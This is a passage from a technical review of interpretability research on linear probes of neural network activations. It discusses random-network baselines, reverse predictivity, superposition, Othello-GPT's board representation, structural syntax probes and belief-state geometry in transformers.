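A layer with *d* entries contains a random sample of *d* values of ω. If a probe gives entry *i* the weight β(ωᵢ)/d, its output is the average over that sample. A larger sample tends to come closer to the full average. If no entry exceeds *K* in size and the average of β² is at most R², the expected squared error is at most K²R²/d. With K = 1 and R = 3, 900 entries bring this bound down to 0.01. Properties that vary more abruptly with the input have a larger *R* and need a wider layer.

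A property can be linearly decodable even when the activations follow a curved or bent path as it varies. Take a number *z* between −1 and 1 and a layer with two entries, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z). The first entry minus the second is always *z*, so a linear probe can recover *z* without error. But the activations form a corner rather than a straight line. As *z* rises from −1 to 1, the activation moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0), then turns and moves to (1, 0).

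In a wide enough layer, the probability that a linear probe fits well is close to 1 even if the network has learned no structure. We can't tell from the theory whether the layers of real networks, with hundreds or thousands of entries, are wide enough for a given property, so we have to measure it.

### A stricter definition and three diagnostics

Kutluozen and colleagues propose a stronger claim that a random network would usually fail. They call a network a linear world model of certain factors, such as the positions of objects in a picture, if those factors account for most of the variation in its activations. Let *z* be the list of factors, rescaled so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Then the activation is

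a = Wz + μ + ε, with E‖ε‖² ≤ σ²‖W‖²

Here *W* is a matrix with one column per factor, μ is a constant, and ε is a remainder uncorrelated with the factors. ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of *W*, which equals the variance that the factors contribute. The first equation can describe any network's activations, because linear regression always leaves an uncorrelated remainder. The definition therefore constrains a network only through σ², which limits the size of the remainder relative to the part that is linear in the factors.

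The three diagnostics test for consequences of this definition.

**Reverse predictivity.** A probe predicts the factors from the activation, and its score is the forward R², the share of the variation in the factors that it reproduces. For the reverse R², the researcher fits a linear map in the other direction and measures how much of the activation it reproduces:

reverse R² = 1 − E‖a − Wz − μ‖² / E‖a − E(a)‖²

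In the corner example, reverse R² is 0.8 if all values of *z* are equally probable, because ReLU(z) equals z/2 + |z|/2 and the second term isn't linear in *z*. If the layer had eight more entries, each equal to |z|, reverse R² would fall to 0.19, although the probe would still make no errors.

There is also a ceiling on reverse R². A linear map from *r* independent factors can fill at most *r* dimensions, so it can't reproduce more than the variation along the *r* directions in which the activations vary most, known as the leading principal components. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the components, from largest to smallest, the ceiling is

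C = (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Dividing reverse R² by *C* makes networks with different patterns of variation easier to compare.

**Spectral concentration.** This measures whether the factors occupy the leading components. For each of the first *r* components, the researcher calculates the share of its variation that is linear in the factors, then averages the *r* shares:

SC = (R₁² + … + Rᵣ²) / r

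Each component counts equally, however much of the total variation it carries.

In a transfer test, the researcher trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another, for instance on pictures in a different style. If the network represents position the same way in both styles, the probe should still work.

A linear world model with a small σ² should score near the maximum on all three diagnostics. Scores that high don't establish that a network has such a model, so Kutluozen and colleagues treat them only as necessary conditions.

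### Results for random and trained networks

Kutluozen and colleagues first ran a simulation with two known factors, each a number between −1 and 1. They passed the two numbers through 256 fixed random cosine functions and fed the results to a small network. They left some networks at their random starting weights and trained others to output the two numbers through a linear readout. Some training runs used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the transfer test, they trained a probe on pairs of numbers near (0, 0) and tested it on pairs further out.

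| Network with 1,024 entries | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Spectral concentration | Transfer R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.79 | close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained, weight decay | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The forward R² of the random networks was close to 1 by a width of about 100, so at that width and above, a probe's accuracy couldn't distinguish them from trained networks. Reverse R² distinguished the two at every width. It stayed near 0.2 in wide random networks, perhaps because the cosines that the network receives as input already have a reverse R² of about 0.25. The other two diagnostics worked better in narrow networks than in wide ones.

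Weight decay made a difference because reading a factor from a direction with little variation requires large weights. Penalising large weights favours networks in which the factors account for more of the variation. Two trained networks can therefore both have perfect forward scores but differ in form because of one training setting.

The main experiment used DINOv3, an image model that Meta trained without labels. Kutluozen and colleagues generated 10,000 cartoon scenes in each of two styles, underwater and Wild West. Every scene contained four people and two animals, and the factors were the 12 coordinates of their positions. The activation was the model's 768-entry summary of the whole picture, and the null model was the same architecture with random weights.

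| Measure | DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², cross-validated penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation after transfer to the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The first two rows differ only in how the researchers trained the probe. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. The random networks' activations have 14 to 29 times less variance than those of the trained networks, so a probe needs larger weights to read them, and a fixed penalty limits those weights. When the researchers chose the penalty by cross-validation, the random network's score doubled, while DINOv3's hardly changed. A reader who saw only the first row would greatly overestimate how much the probe's success depends on the network's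 training.

Even with the better penalty, the random network didn't match DINOv3, so at this width the theory of random features doesn't fully explain the probe's success. The shortfall was largest for the animals, which are small. But a reverse R² of 0.18 means that the 12 coordinates linearly explain only 18% of the variation in the activations, about a third of their ceiling. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 lies somewhere between a random feature map and a linear world model.

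Accuracy and reverse predictivity can move in opposite directions. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, forward R² rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while reverse R² fell from 0.26 to 0.17. Positions were easier to decode from the larger models' activations but accounted for a smaller share of the variation in them.

The diagnostics also have false positives. On dSprites, a standard set of pictures of single shapes, DINOv3 had a reverse R² of 0.09, while its counterpart with random weights had 0.61. This is probably because position and size account for much of the variation between pixels in such simple pictures, so a network that merely passes the picture on can score highly. On 3D Shapes, a similar set, the raw pixels reached 0.84. Some comparisons also changed sign when the researchers encoded the factors differently, for example by treating an angle as a plain number rather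 than a point on a circle. In CLIP, another image model, probes on random weights transferred between the cartoon styles almost as well as probes on trained weights.

### What a low reverse score leaves open

The linear representation hypothesis doesn't require any feature to account for most of a layer's variation. Suppose that a layer represents 1,000 independent features along perpendicular directions, all equally strong. The hypothesis is true of this layer, but 12 of these features account for only 1.2% of the variation, so their reverse R² is 0.012. Dividing by the ceiling solves this problem, because the ceiling is also 0.012. But if the other 988 features were twice as strong, the 12 would reach only a quarter of the ceiling, even though they would still be represented linearly. DINOv3's score of about a third could therefore mean that it represents positions linearly and many other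 things more strongly. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures underrate features on directions with little variation, and that low scores rule out only a linear world model of the chosen factors.

It can also be unclear whether a bend in the activations counts against linearity. In the example with the corner, the activation equals *z* times (½, −½) plus |*z*| times (½, ½). We can describe this as a curved representation of *z*, or as two features, *z* and |*z*|, each with its own direction. No measurement of the activations can distinguish these descriptions, because both give the same points. Counting |*z*| as a feature would require an independent reason, such as interventions showing that later layers use it.

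What an accurate linear probe shows depends on what "represents linearly" means. If it means only that the property can be read along some direction, high accuracy on new data establishes it almost by definition, but a wide random network may satisfy it too. If it means that the activation mostly moves along one fixed direction as the property changes, accuracy isn't enough, since the probe for the corner was perfect even though the activation didn't move that way. If it means that training gave the property its own direction, the researcher needs at least a random network for comparison, with a probe tuned separately for it.

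### Features that are linear but not linearly readable

A probe can also fail when the hypothesis is true. The earlier example of two features stored in a single number showed that linear representation doesn't guarantee linear accessibility. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) write in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that researchers routinely confuse the two.

In a second example, based on the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy network, a probe can look perfect until a new combination of features appears. Five unit vectors, v₁ to v₅, one for each feature, point in directions 72 degrees apart in a plane. Each feature is either on, with a strength of 1, or off, and at most two are on at once. The activation is the sum of the vectors for the features that are on. Each of the 16 possible states (none, five single features and ten pairs) gives a different point in the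 plane, so the activation always identifies which features are on.

A linear probe still can't detect feature 1 reliably. If its direction is v₁, its output in some of the states is:

| Features that are on | Output |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 5 | 1.31 |
| 1 alone | 1.00 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.62 |
| 2 alone, or 5 alone | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3, or 1 and 4 | 0.19 |
| None | 0.00 |

A threshold low enough to accept features 1 and 3 together, at 0.19, would also accept features 2 and 5 together, at 0.62. Changing the probe's direction doesn't help. The sum v₁ + v₃ equals 0.62 times v₂, so it lies on the line between the origin, where nothing is on, and v₂, where only feature 2 is on. A linear probe's output at a point between two others lies between its outputs at those two, so no threshold can separate v₁ + v₃ from both the origin and v₂. A nonlinear decoder could look up the nearest of the 16 points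 and never make a mistake.

With a threshold of 0.8, the probe along v₁ is right in 14 of the 16 states. It misses feature 1 only when feature 3 or 4 is also on. If neither pair occurred in the training or test data, the probe would score 100% but fail whenever one of the pairs appeared later.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested for this kind of failure in artificial data by keeping certain combinations of features out of training. With up to 500 features, a linear probe was right about 83% of the time on the new combinations. Sparse coding, which runs a separate search for each activation to find a few directions that rebuild it, reached 92% when it had to learn the directions from data and about 97% when it was given the true ones. The activations therefore contained information that a linear map wasn't enough to extract.

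They also estimate how large the difference could be in a language model. With a million features, of which 100 are active, nonlinear methods need about 100 × ln(1,000,000/100), or roughly 920, dimensions. Linear recovery needs about 20,000, because its requirement grows almost with the square of the number of active features. A typical layer has about 4,096 dimensions. These calculations leave out constant factors, so they are a better guide to how the two requirements grow than to how many dimensions a real layer needs.

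The larger estimate is also for the worst case, in which one linear decoder has to work for every possible combination of active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, shows that far fewer dimensions can suffice if the decoder needs to work only with high probability on any given combination. For *m* features with random directions, of which *k* are active, and ignoring noise, it is enough that

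d ≥ (2k/e²) ln(2m/δ)

where *e* is the largest acceptable error in any feature and δ is the probability of exceeding it. With a million features, an acceptable error of 0.5 and a δ of 1%, this comes to about 3,100 dimensions for 20 active features and 15,300 for 100. A layer of 4,096 entries would be enough in the first case. In the second case the formula gives no guarantee, though it is conservative and decoding might still work.

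Little direct evidence shows how often probes fail in this way on real language models. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared methods on eight text-classification tasks with the model Gemma-2-2B, linear probes averaged 95.6% and sparse coding 95.8%. But these tasks don't withhold combinations of features, and the researchers know of no public natural-language benchmark that does.

A failed probe is weaker evidence against the hypothesis if a network can represent a property linearly without a linear probe being able to read it accurately. In the earlier Bayesian example, with *q* at 0.1, a bad fit reduced the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.05. If interference between features lowers the chance of a good fit when the hypothesis is true from 95% to 60%, the same bad fit reduces the probability only to 0.31.

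### Othello-GPT and the choice of labels

A linear probe can also fail because the researcher has trained it to predict the wrong property. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 tiles, and each move turns over some of the opponent's discs. The model learned to predict legal next moves without being given the board. A version trained on 20 million random games predicted an illegal move only 0.01% of the time.

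Li and colleagues trained probes to tell whether each tile was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time on the trained network, not much better than 26.7% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time on the trained network, but more than 25% of the time on the random one. The researchers concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have "a simple linear form".

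Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same network with different labels. They trained their probes to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), rather than black discs from white ones.

| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
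| One hidden layer | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra explains the difference. For an occupied tile, let *m* be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is *m* × *t*. Even if *m* and *t* both have directions, a linear map can add but not multiply them, while a probe with a hidden layer can do both.

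This also roughly predicts the linear probe's low accuracy. The game starts with 60 empty tiles and each move fills one, so on average about 47% of the board is empty. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time. That is close to the 75% in the table and the 71% to 73% that Li and colleagues found with random weights.

Others have since replicated and extended the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracies with the new labels, and finds that the linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of Othello-GPT. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) adds linear probes for whether a player has just placed a disc on a tile, and uses them to help check simple rules for what individual neurons do. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*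 tests seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports up to 99% accuracy in matching their representations to the board without labels. This result bears more on whether the information is present than on how it is represented. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) cautions that linear probes measure how accessible a feature is but don't separate overlapping features. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest applying their diagnostics to the Othello probes, which would show how much of the network's variation the board accounts for.

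The new labels could be seen as either testing the linear representation hypothesis or rescuing it. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda sees them as a success for the hypothesis. The original result had looked like strong evidence for a nonlinear representation, and he writes that the discovery of a linear one underneath "shows the real predictive power of this hypothesis".

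A sceptic could reply that the hypothesis predicted only that *some* description of the board would be linear, and that with enough descriptions to choose from, there usually is a linear one. Every direction in a layer defines a property that a probe can read perfectly, namely the activation's position along it. Nanda and colleagues raise a version of this problem themselves. Suppose a network calculates the gravitational force between two objects and one of its neurons tracks the square of the distance between them. One could call the neuron's activity a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

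But there was a reason to choose the new labels. The rules of Othello are the same for both players, so a network that tracks "mine" and "yours" can find legal moves the same way on every turn, while one that tracks colours must also account for whose turn it is. Nanda and colleagues admit that this seems obvious only in hindsight. They also found evidence besides the probe's score that the network tracks "mine" and "yours". Some of its attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's.

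The old labels, black and white, are also a better control than random ones. They can be calculated from the game record just as "mine" and "yours" can, and a probe with a hidden layer recovers them almost perfectly. Yet linear probes with the same number of weights, trained on activations from the same network, succeeded with "mine" and "yours" and failed with black and white. If this layer were so rich that a linear map could read any property of the board from it, both should have succeeded. A random network would be a useful second control, but it is unclear from the published figures how well a linear probe does on one with the new labels. Nanda and colleagues report an accuracy of 34% to 37%, which is worse than always answering "empty".

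The claim that Othello-GPT represents black and white linearly therefore failed its test, while the claim that it represents "mine" and "yours" linearly passed a fairly severe one. These results support the general hypothesis less strongly, because it didn't specify which labels would work. The strength of that support depends partly on how many other labels would have counted as a success. Finding a linear description among two candidates is much stronger evidence than finding one among two hundred.

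## What does it show when a probe built to a predicted geometry fits?

An ordinary linear probe assumes that a property can be read from a weighted sum of an activation's entries. Some probes also assume a shape, for instance that the distances between words' activations match the distances between those words in a grammar tree. A good fit to a specific shape can be stronger evidence than a good fit to a single direction, because a shape can be wrong in more ways, but only if the reported score would drop when the shape was wrong. The usual scores for grammar trees often would not drop in that case.

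### The structural probe

A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "old dogs sleep", "old" depends on "dogs", which depends on "sleep". The syntactic distance between two words is the number of links between them, so it is 1 for "old" and "dogs" and 2 for "old" and "sleep". Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, from 2019, looks for these distances in a language model's activations. Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, set out the procedure:

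1. The language model reads a sentence and produces an activation hᵢ for each word.
2. The probe multiplies every activation by the same learned matrix *B*, which turns it into a point Bhᵢ.
3. The predicted syntactic distance between two words is the squared distance between their points, ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖².
4. Training adjusts *B* to shrink the differences between these predictions and the distances in trees that linguists have annotated.
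5. For a new sentence, an algorithm joins all the words with the shortest possible set of links, known as a minimum spanning tree. This is the predicted tree.

If the probe places the three words in the example, A, B and C, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the squared distance is 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C, and 1² + 1² = 2 from A to C. All three equal the tree distances. The ordinary distance from A to C is √2, about 1.41, which is shorter than the tree distance of 2.

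Ordinary distances would also work for this chain if the words lay on a straight line at 0, 1 and 2. They fail when trees branch. If three words depend on a fourth, each must be 1 away from it and 2 away from the other two. Two words can lie on opposite sides of the fourth, but three can't all be opposite one another. With squared distances, the three can lie in perpendicular directions from the fourth. Squared distances fit any tree exactly if each link has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others, because squared lengths along perpendicular directions add up.

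According to Hall Maudslay and colleagues, Hewitt and Manning squared the distances because this gave better results. Other researchers later offered a theoretical reason for squaring them. So this part of the geometry was originally chosen to suit the data rather than predicted.

A perfect fit to a single sentence would be no evidence for the predicted shape, for the same reason that a sentiment probe's accuracy on its training words is little evidence. In multilingual BERT, a language model from Google, each activation has 768 entries, so for a sentence of 20 words there is almost always a *B* that fits the correct tree perfectly, and another for every incorrect tree. The shape can be tested only because the same *B* has to fit thousands of sentences, including ones that weren't used to find it.

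### Trees without tree distances

Researchers usually score the probe by the percentage of links in its predicted tree that are correct (UUAS) and by the rank correlation between predicted and annotated distances (DSpr), which measures how well the probe orders pairs of words from near to far. A probe can get perfect scores on both even if its distances are wrong. If it gave the three pairs among A, B and C squared distances of 1, 1 and 1.1, both scores would be perfect, although the shape requires the last distance to be 2.

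Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested how much the training objective matters by comparing the structural probe with a simple parser. The parser used the same distance formula and learned a matrix of the same size from the same annotated sentences. Its training compares the total length of the correct tree's links with that of the shortest tree, so linked words have to be close, but words far apart in the tree don't have to be at any particular distance.

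On multilingual BERT, the parser recovered more links in seven of nine languages, with a lead of 11.1 percentage points in English. The structural probe had the higher rank correlation in all nine. When the researchers turned each method's output into a tree and measured distances within that tree, the mean difference in rank correlation shrank to 0.0006.

The network and the number of parameters were the same, so the difference of 11.1 points came from the training objective. The weaker assumption that linked words are closer together than unlinked words was enough to recover the trees, and usually recovered them more accurately. A high percentage of correct links is therefore little evidence that squared distances equal tree distances.

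A reviewer objected that the parser had the tree constraint built in, so its results couldn't show whether a probe would find trees without that constraint. Hall Maudslay and colleagues agreed but replied that the structural probe is trained on the same trees, converted into tables of distances.

### Nonsense sentences

A probe could also recover trees by using word meanings. It might place "dogs" and "bark" close together because they often go together. To remove such cues, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced words in an English test set with invented ones of the same grammatical type, which left the correct trees unchanged. For example, "the dogs chase a ball" might become "the blems frolt a sprake". They trained the structural probe and the parser on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and tested them on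 both normal and altered sentences.

With the parser, the percentage of correct links fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models, but BERT still led the best baseline by 20.4 points. With the structural probe, the models did less well against simple baselines. One baseline ignored the words and always guessed the tree whose links were most common in training for sentences of that length. BERT's lead over it in rank correlation fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 scored by linking each word to the next.

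Even on normal sentences, BERT's rank correlation was only 0.078 higher than that of a method that didn't use the words. Sentences have a limited range of common shapes, and a five-word sentence has only 125 possible trees if links have no labels or directions.

Hall Maudslay and Cotterell don't conclude that the models lack syntax. The probes had never seen invented words in training, so the fall may reflect a weakness in the probes, and there were too few invented words to retrain them on. Still, the experiment is a reason to doubt that a fit on normal sentences depends on grammar alone, though BERT's remaining lead suggests that part of the fit does depend on grammar.

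### Two ways to draw the same tree

Linguists also disagree about which tree is correct. Universal Dependencies, the most common standard in this research, links content words directly where possible. In "has chased the cat from the room", it makes "chased" the root of the tree and links it to "room". A rival standard, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, makes "has" the root, links "chased" to "from", and links "from" to "room".

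In *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) trained structural probes on both kinds of tree in 13 languages. They added a second probe for a word's depth below the root to recover the direction of links. With multilingual BERT, the first standard scored 3 percentage points higher than the other in one of the best layers and 4 points higher when they combined the layers. The gap was more than 10 points in Italian and Japanese, but Basque, Turkish and Finnish showed no such preference, and the other standard scored higher in some of their layers.

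This could mean that BERT organizes sentences more like the first standard does. But the second standard produces taller trees, with an average of 5.91 links from the root to the deepest word instead of 4.20. Across languages, the increase in height correlated at 0.82 with the first standard's advantage. Kulmizev and colleagues considered whether the taller trees were harder to learn. When they trained full parsers, the two standards scored almost the same, at 89.9% and 89.6%.

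That result rules out a general difference in difficulty between the standards, but one could still be harder for this probe, which, unlike a full parser, has to turn every long path into a large squared distance. To test whether the better fit to flatter trees comes from BERT or from the probe, one could construct artificial activations that follow each standard equally well and check whether the probe still fits the flatter trees better.

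### A non-linear rival

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, kept the learned matrix but replaced the squared distance *s* between two points with

D = 2 − 2 exp(−s / 2σ²)

where σ is a constant. They call this an RBF probe, after the radial basis function in the formula. It has the same number of parameters as the linear version. White and colleagues tested both on multilingual BERT.

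| Language | Correct links, linear | Correct links, RBF | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.4% | 61.0% | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| English | 58.0% | 62.8% | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Finnish | 59.9% | 63.1% | 0.756 | 0.738 |
| Korean | 68.6% | 71.9% | 0.703 | 0.692 |
| Tamil | 48.5% | 57.0% | 0.512 | 0.538 |
| Turkish | 58.9% | 61.7% | 0.678 | 0.684 |

The RBF probe recovered more links in all six languages, and White and colleagues infer that BERT encodes at least some of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly. They note that the RBF formula resembles BERT's attention mechanism, which would explain why two other non-linear formulas gave no consistent improvement.

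The formula undermines the inference. *D* always rises with *s*, so both put pairs of words in the same order. The minimum spanning tree and the rank correlation depend only on that order, so both are the same for the linear and RBF probes when the probes use the same matrix. The linear probe could therefore have scored just as well using the matrix that RBF training found.

The improvement must therefore come from training, probably because *D* levels off at 2 for distant words. White and colleagues note that this makes the probe concentrate on words that are close together. The parser also concentrated on nearby words, and it beat the structural probe in English by more than the RBF probe did. The new formula describes the shape less well in one respect, because it can't produce a distance above 2 and many tree distances are larger.

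### A polar rival

The structural probe treats "cats chase mice" and "mice chase cats" alike, since it ignores the type and direction of a link. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) propose in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* that distance marks whether two words are linked, and that the direction from one word to the other marks the type of link. Their polar probe is also a single learned matrix, but it is trained with a second objective, that links of the same type, such as subject, point the same way and links of different types are perpendicular.

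One test measured how well the angle between two links indicates whether they have the same type, where guessing scores 50%. The polar probe scored 95% and the structural probe 74%. Raw activations without a probe scored 80%, probably because nouns and verbs already lie in different regions. A polar probe trained on a network with random weights scored 50%, so the polar fit depended on what the network had learned, unlike some of the linear fits described earlier.

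The comparison with the structural probe is less informative, because that probe was never trained on the types of links. Both probes were trained to identify the links themselves, and they did equally well on the percentage they got correct. The polar probe's geometry looks like an addition to the structural probe's geometry rather than an alternative to it.

But the two shapes conflict in some phrases. In "photos of friends of Anna", the link from "photos" to "friends" has the same type as the link from "friends" to "Anna". On the polar shape, both links point the same way, so the words lie at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the squared distance from "photos" to "Anna" is 4. The structural shape requires a right angle between the links, which makes the squared distance 2. Similarly, two adjectives that describe the same noun would fall on the same point in the polar shape but should have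 a squared distance of 2 in the structural one. Average scores over ordinary text can hide these cases. Comparing probes trained on the same labels on these cases alone could provide evidence against one of the shapes, rather than just favouring the better-trained probe.

### Distinctions that the probe never learned

Researchers also use the structural probe to measure models, and assume its geometry is correct. *Derivational Probing* (2025) tracks the percentage of correct links across BERT's layers. Links within short phrases appear in lower layers than links between the main verb and its dependents. The study also connects the layer where links appear with errors in matching verbs to their subjects, but the smaller version of BERT made only 16 such errors in 1,000 sentences.

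Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained probes on tree distances and looked for differences where the tree distance stays the same. They used questions such as:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In each question, one link separates the second pronoun from the last verb. But in most layers of all 13 models tested, the probe placed the two words further apart in the "expect" question than in the "see" question, and closer together in the "think" question. The differences were typically 0.1 to 0.3. Chen and Chin explain the pattern using Noam Chomsky's theory that sentences are built in units called phases. "He" and "ate" share a phase that "him" and "eat" do not.

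A simpler explanation would be that the probe is more accurate on common constructions. A pronoun followed by a tensed verb is one of the most common patterns in English, so the probe may come closer to the correct distance of 1 for that pattern. In a further experiment, Chen and Chin left the question unchanged but replaced the activation of its main verb with one from another type of question. In 8 of the 13 models, all the shifts they predicted appeared, which makes a purely superficial explanation less likely.

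Whichever explanation is right, squared distances in these models vary with more than the number of links, so the exact version of the tree-distance claim is false even where the probe is useful. A good fit also doesn't mean that the model relies on the trees. Chen and Chin cite a comparison of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the accuracy of structural probes didn't predict how well the models distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

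### A fractal calculated in advance

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which the shape to expect in a network's activations follows from the training data. Theories of grammar don't predict such a shape for sentences. They generated the data with hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Predicting the next tokens well requires estimating the current hidden state from the tokens so far. The resulting list of probabilities, one for each state, is a belief state.

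One of their examples produces sequences of the form 0, 1, random, 0, 1, random. It has three states, named here after what they emit next: "zero", "one" and "random". An observer who doesn't know where the sequence started gives each a probability of ⅓. Then a 1 appears. The "one" state always emits a 1 and the "random" state does so half the time, so the 1 is twice as likely to have come from "one". Each state then moves on to the next, so the new belief is ⅓ for "zero", 0 for "one" and ⅔ for "random". The general rule is

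η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

where η is the old belief, *x* is the observed token, and each entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting *x* while moving from one given state to another.

Different beliefs can imply the same next token. After seeing 1 and then 0, the observer gives the states "zero" and "one" a probability of ½ each. After 0 and then 1, the state is certainly "random". In both cases the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The token after that has a ¼ chance of being 0 in the first case and is certain to be 0 in the second, so a model that discarded the difference would predict it badly.

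Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle. For another process, called Mess3, the points for all possible sequences form an intricate fractal. Shai and colleagues calculated it from the process, trained a small transformer on the sequences, and used linear regression to predict each belief from the network's activation *a*:

η ≈ Wa + c

The activations had 64 entries. The predicted points closely reproduced the fractal.

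### What the controls rule out

Shai and colleagues fitted the regression to only 20% of the sequences and tested it on the other 80%, where the fractal was still clear. When they shuffled the targets, pairing each activation with the belief from another sequence, the regression placed every activation near the centre of the triangle. These two tests rule out the possibility that a regression with 64 inputs could produce any figure it was fitted to.

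A good fit doesn't show that training created the structure, because a linear probe can also succeed on a wide enough network with random weights. Shai and colleagues repeated the analysis at several points during training and found that the fractal emerged gradually as the regression error and the network's prediction error fell. This is good evidence that training improved the fit. They don't describe a separate test on untrained networks, though, and it would help to know how well a tuned regression does on random weights or on the last few tokens alone.

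The fractal could also be a by-product of predicting the next token, because beliefs that are far apart in Mess3 tend to imply very different next-token probabilities. Shai and colleagues got better evidence than the fractal from a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many with identical next-token probabilities. Distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in distances between their representations in the network (R² = 0.95), while distances between next-token probabilities explained 31%.

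The belief geometry, however, was poorly represented in each individual layer, including the last. It appeared only when the researchers joined the activations of all layers into one long vector. Their theory allows for this, since the final layer can drop information that isn't needed to predict the next token, but it didn't specify in advance where the geometry would appear. A longer vector also gives a regression more inputs with which to fit the predicted geometry.

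### Why the fractal is a harder test

Both the grammar trees and the fractal existed before anyone examined the activations, but the fractal left researchers fewer choices. With the trees, they could choose between standards for drawing them and between distances and squared distances. With the fractal, the process determines the beliefs. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, but Shai and colleagues remove most of that freedom by using the smallest. The regression's error also grows with any deviation from the fractal's exact positions, whereas a minimum spanning tree can be correct when most distances are wrong.

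The theory also gives a reason to expect information about the belief states, since a network can't predict these sequences as well as possible over time without distinguishing them. Finding that information in a well-trained network is therefore unsurprising. The claim that the network represents it linearly is riskier, because a network could predict well and a linear probe could still fit poorly. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that Rick Goldstein built by hand, which predicts the three-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

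This clarity depended on using small processes, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. Nobody can calculate these beliefs for ordinary language, and Shai and colleagues expect that the beliefs would have too many dimensions for a network to store without compression.

### What the regression supplies by itself

The picture of the fractal is more persuasive than it should be, because it adds no evidence beyond the probe's accuracy score. Suppose someone uses linear regression to predict the latitude and longitude of French cities from a model's activations. If the predictions are accurate, a plot of them will look like France because the targets do. The activations themselves may not be laid out that way, since the regression can rotate, stretch and flatten them, and it discards everything unrelated to the target. It can't bend them, so an accurate fit does show that some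 linear transformation of the activations has the right shape. Even then, the belief states might account for only a small part of what the layer contains.

Later work predicts properties of the geometry that the regression doesn't impose. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) considers data from several independent processes. Ten processes with three states each have 3¹⁰, or 59,049, joint states, so a joint belief needs 59,048 numbers, while ten separate beliefs need only 20. The paper predicts that a network will use the smaller format and keep the separate beliefs in perpendicular parts of the activation space. Regressing onto each belief separately doesn't fix the angles between those parts, so this prediction could fail even if every regression fit well. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) connects the geometry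 with an algorithm that attention could use to update the beliefs.

*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to two processes that respond to each other's outputs. Linear probes recovered the beliefs about each process with an R² of at least 0.992 on held-out data. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation that held one belief, the network's predictions moved about 98% of the way to those expected for the new belief, although this didn't work for every process they tried.

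The probe's R² alone can't show that the network stores the beliefs separately. If two processes have two states each, a joint belief consists of four probabilities, and the belief about the first process is a sum of two of them. A linear probe would therefore recover it just as well from a network that stored only the joint belief. The number of dimensions is more informative. As processes are added, it should grow multiplicatively if the network stores joint beliefs and additively if it stores separate ones. Ehrlich and colleagues report additive growth.

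## Can a probe trained only on a theory's constraints find what the theory describes?

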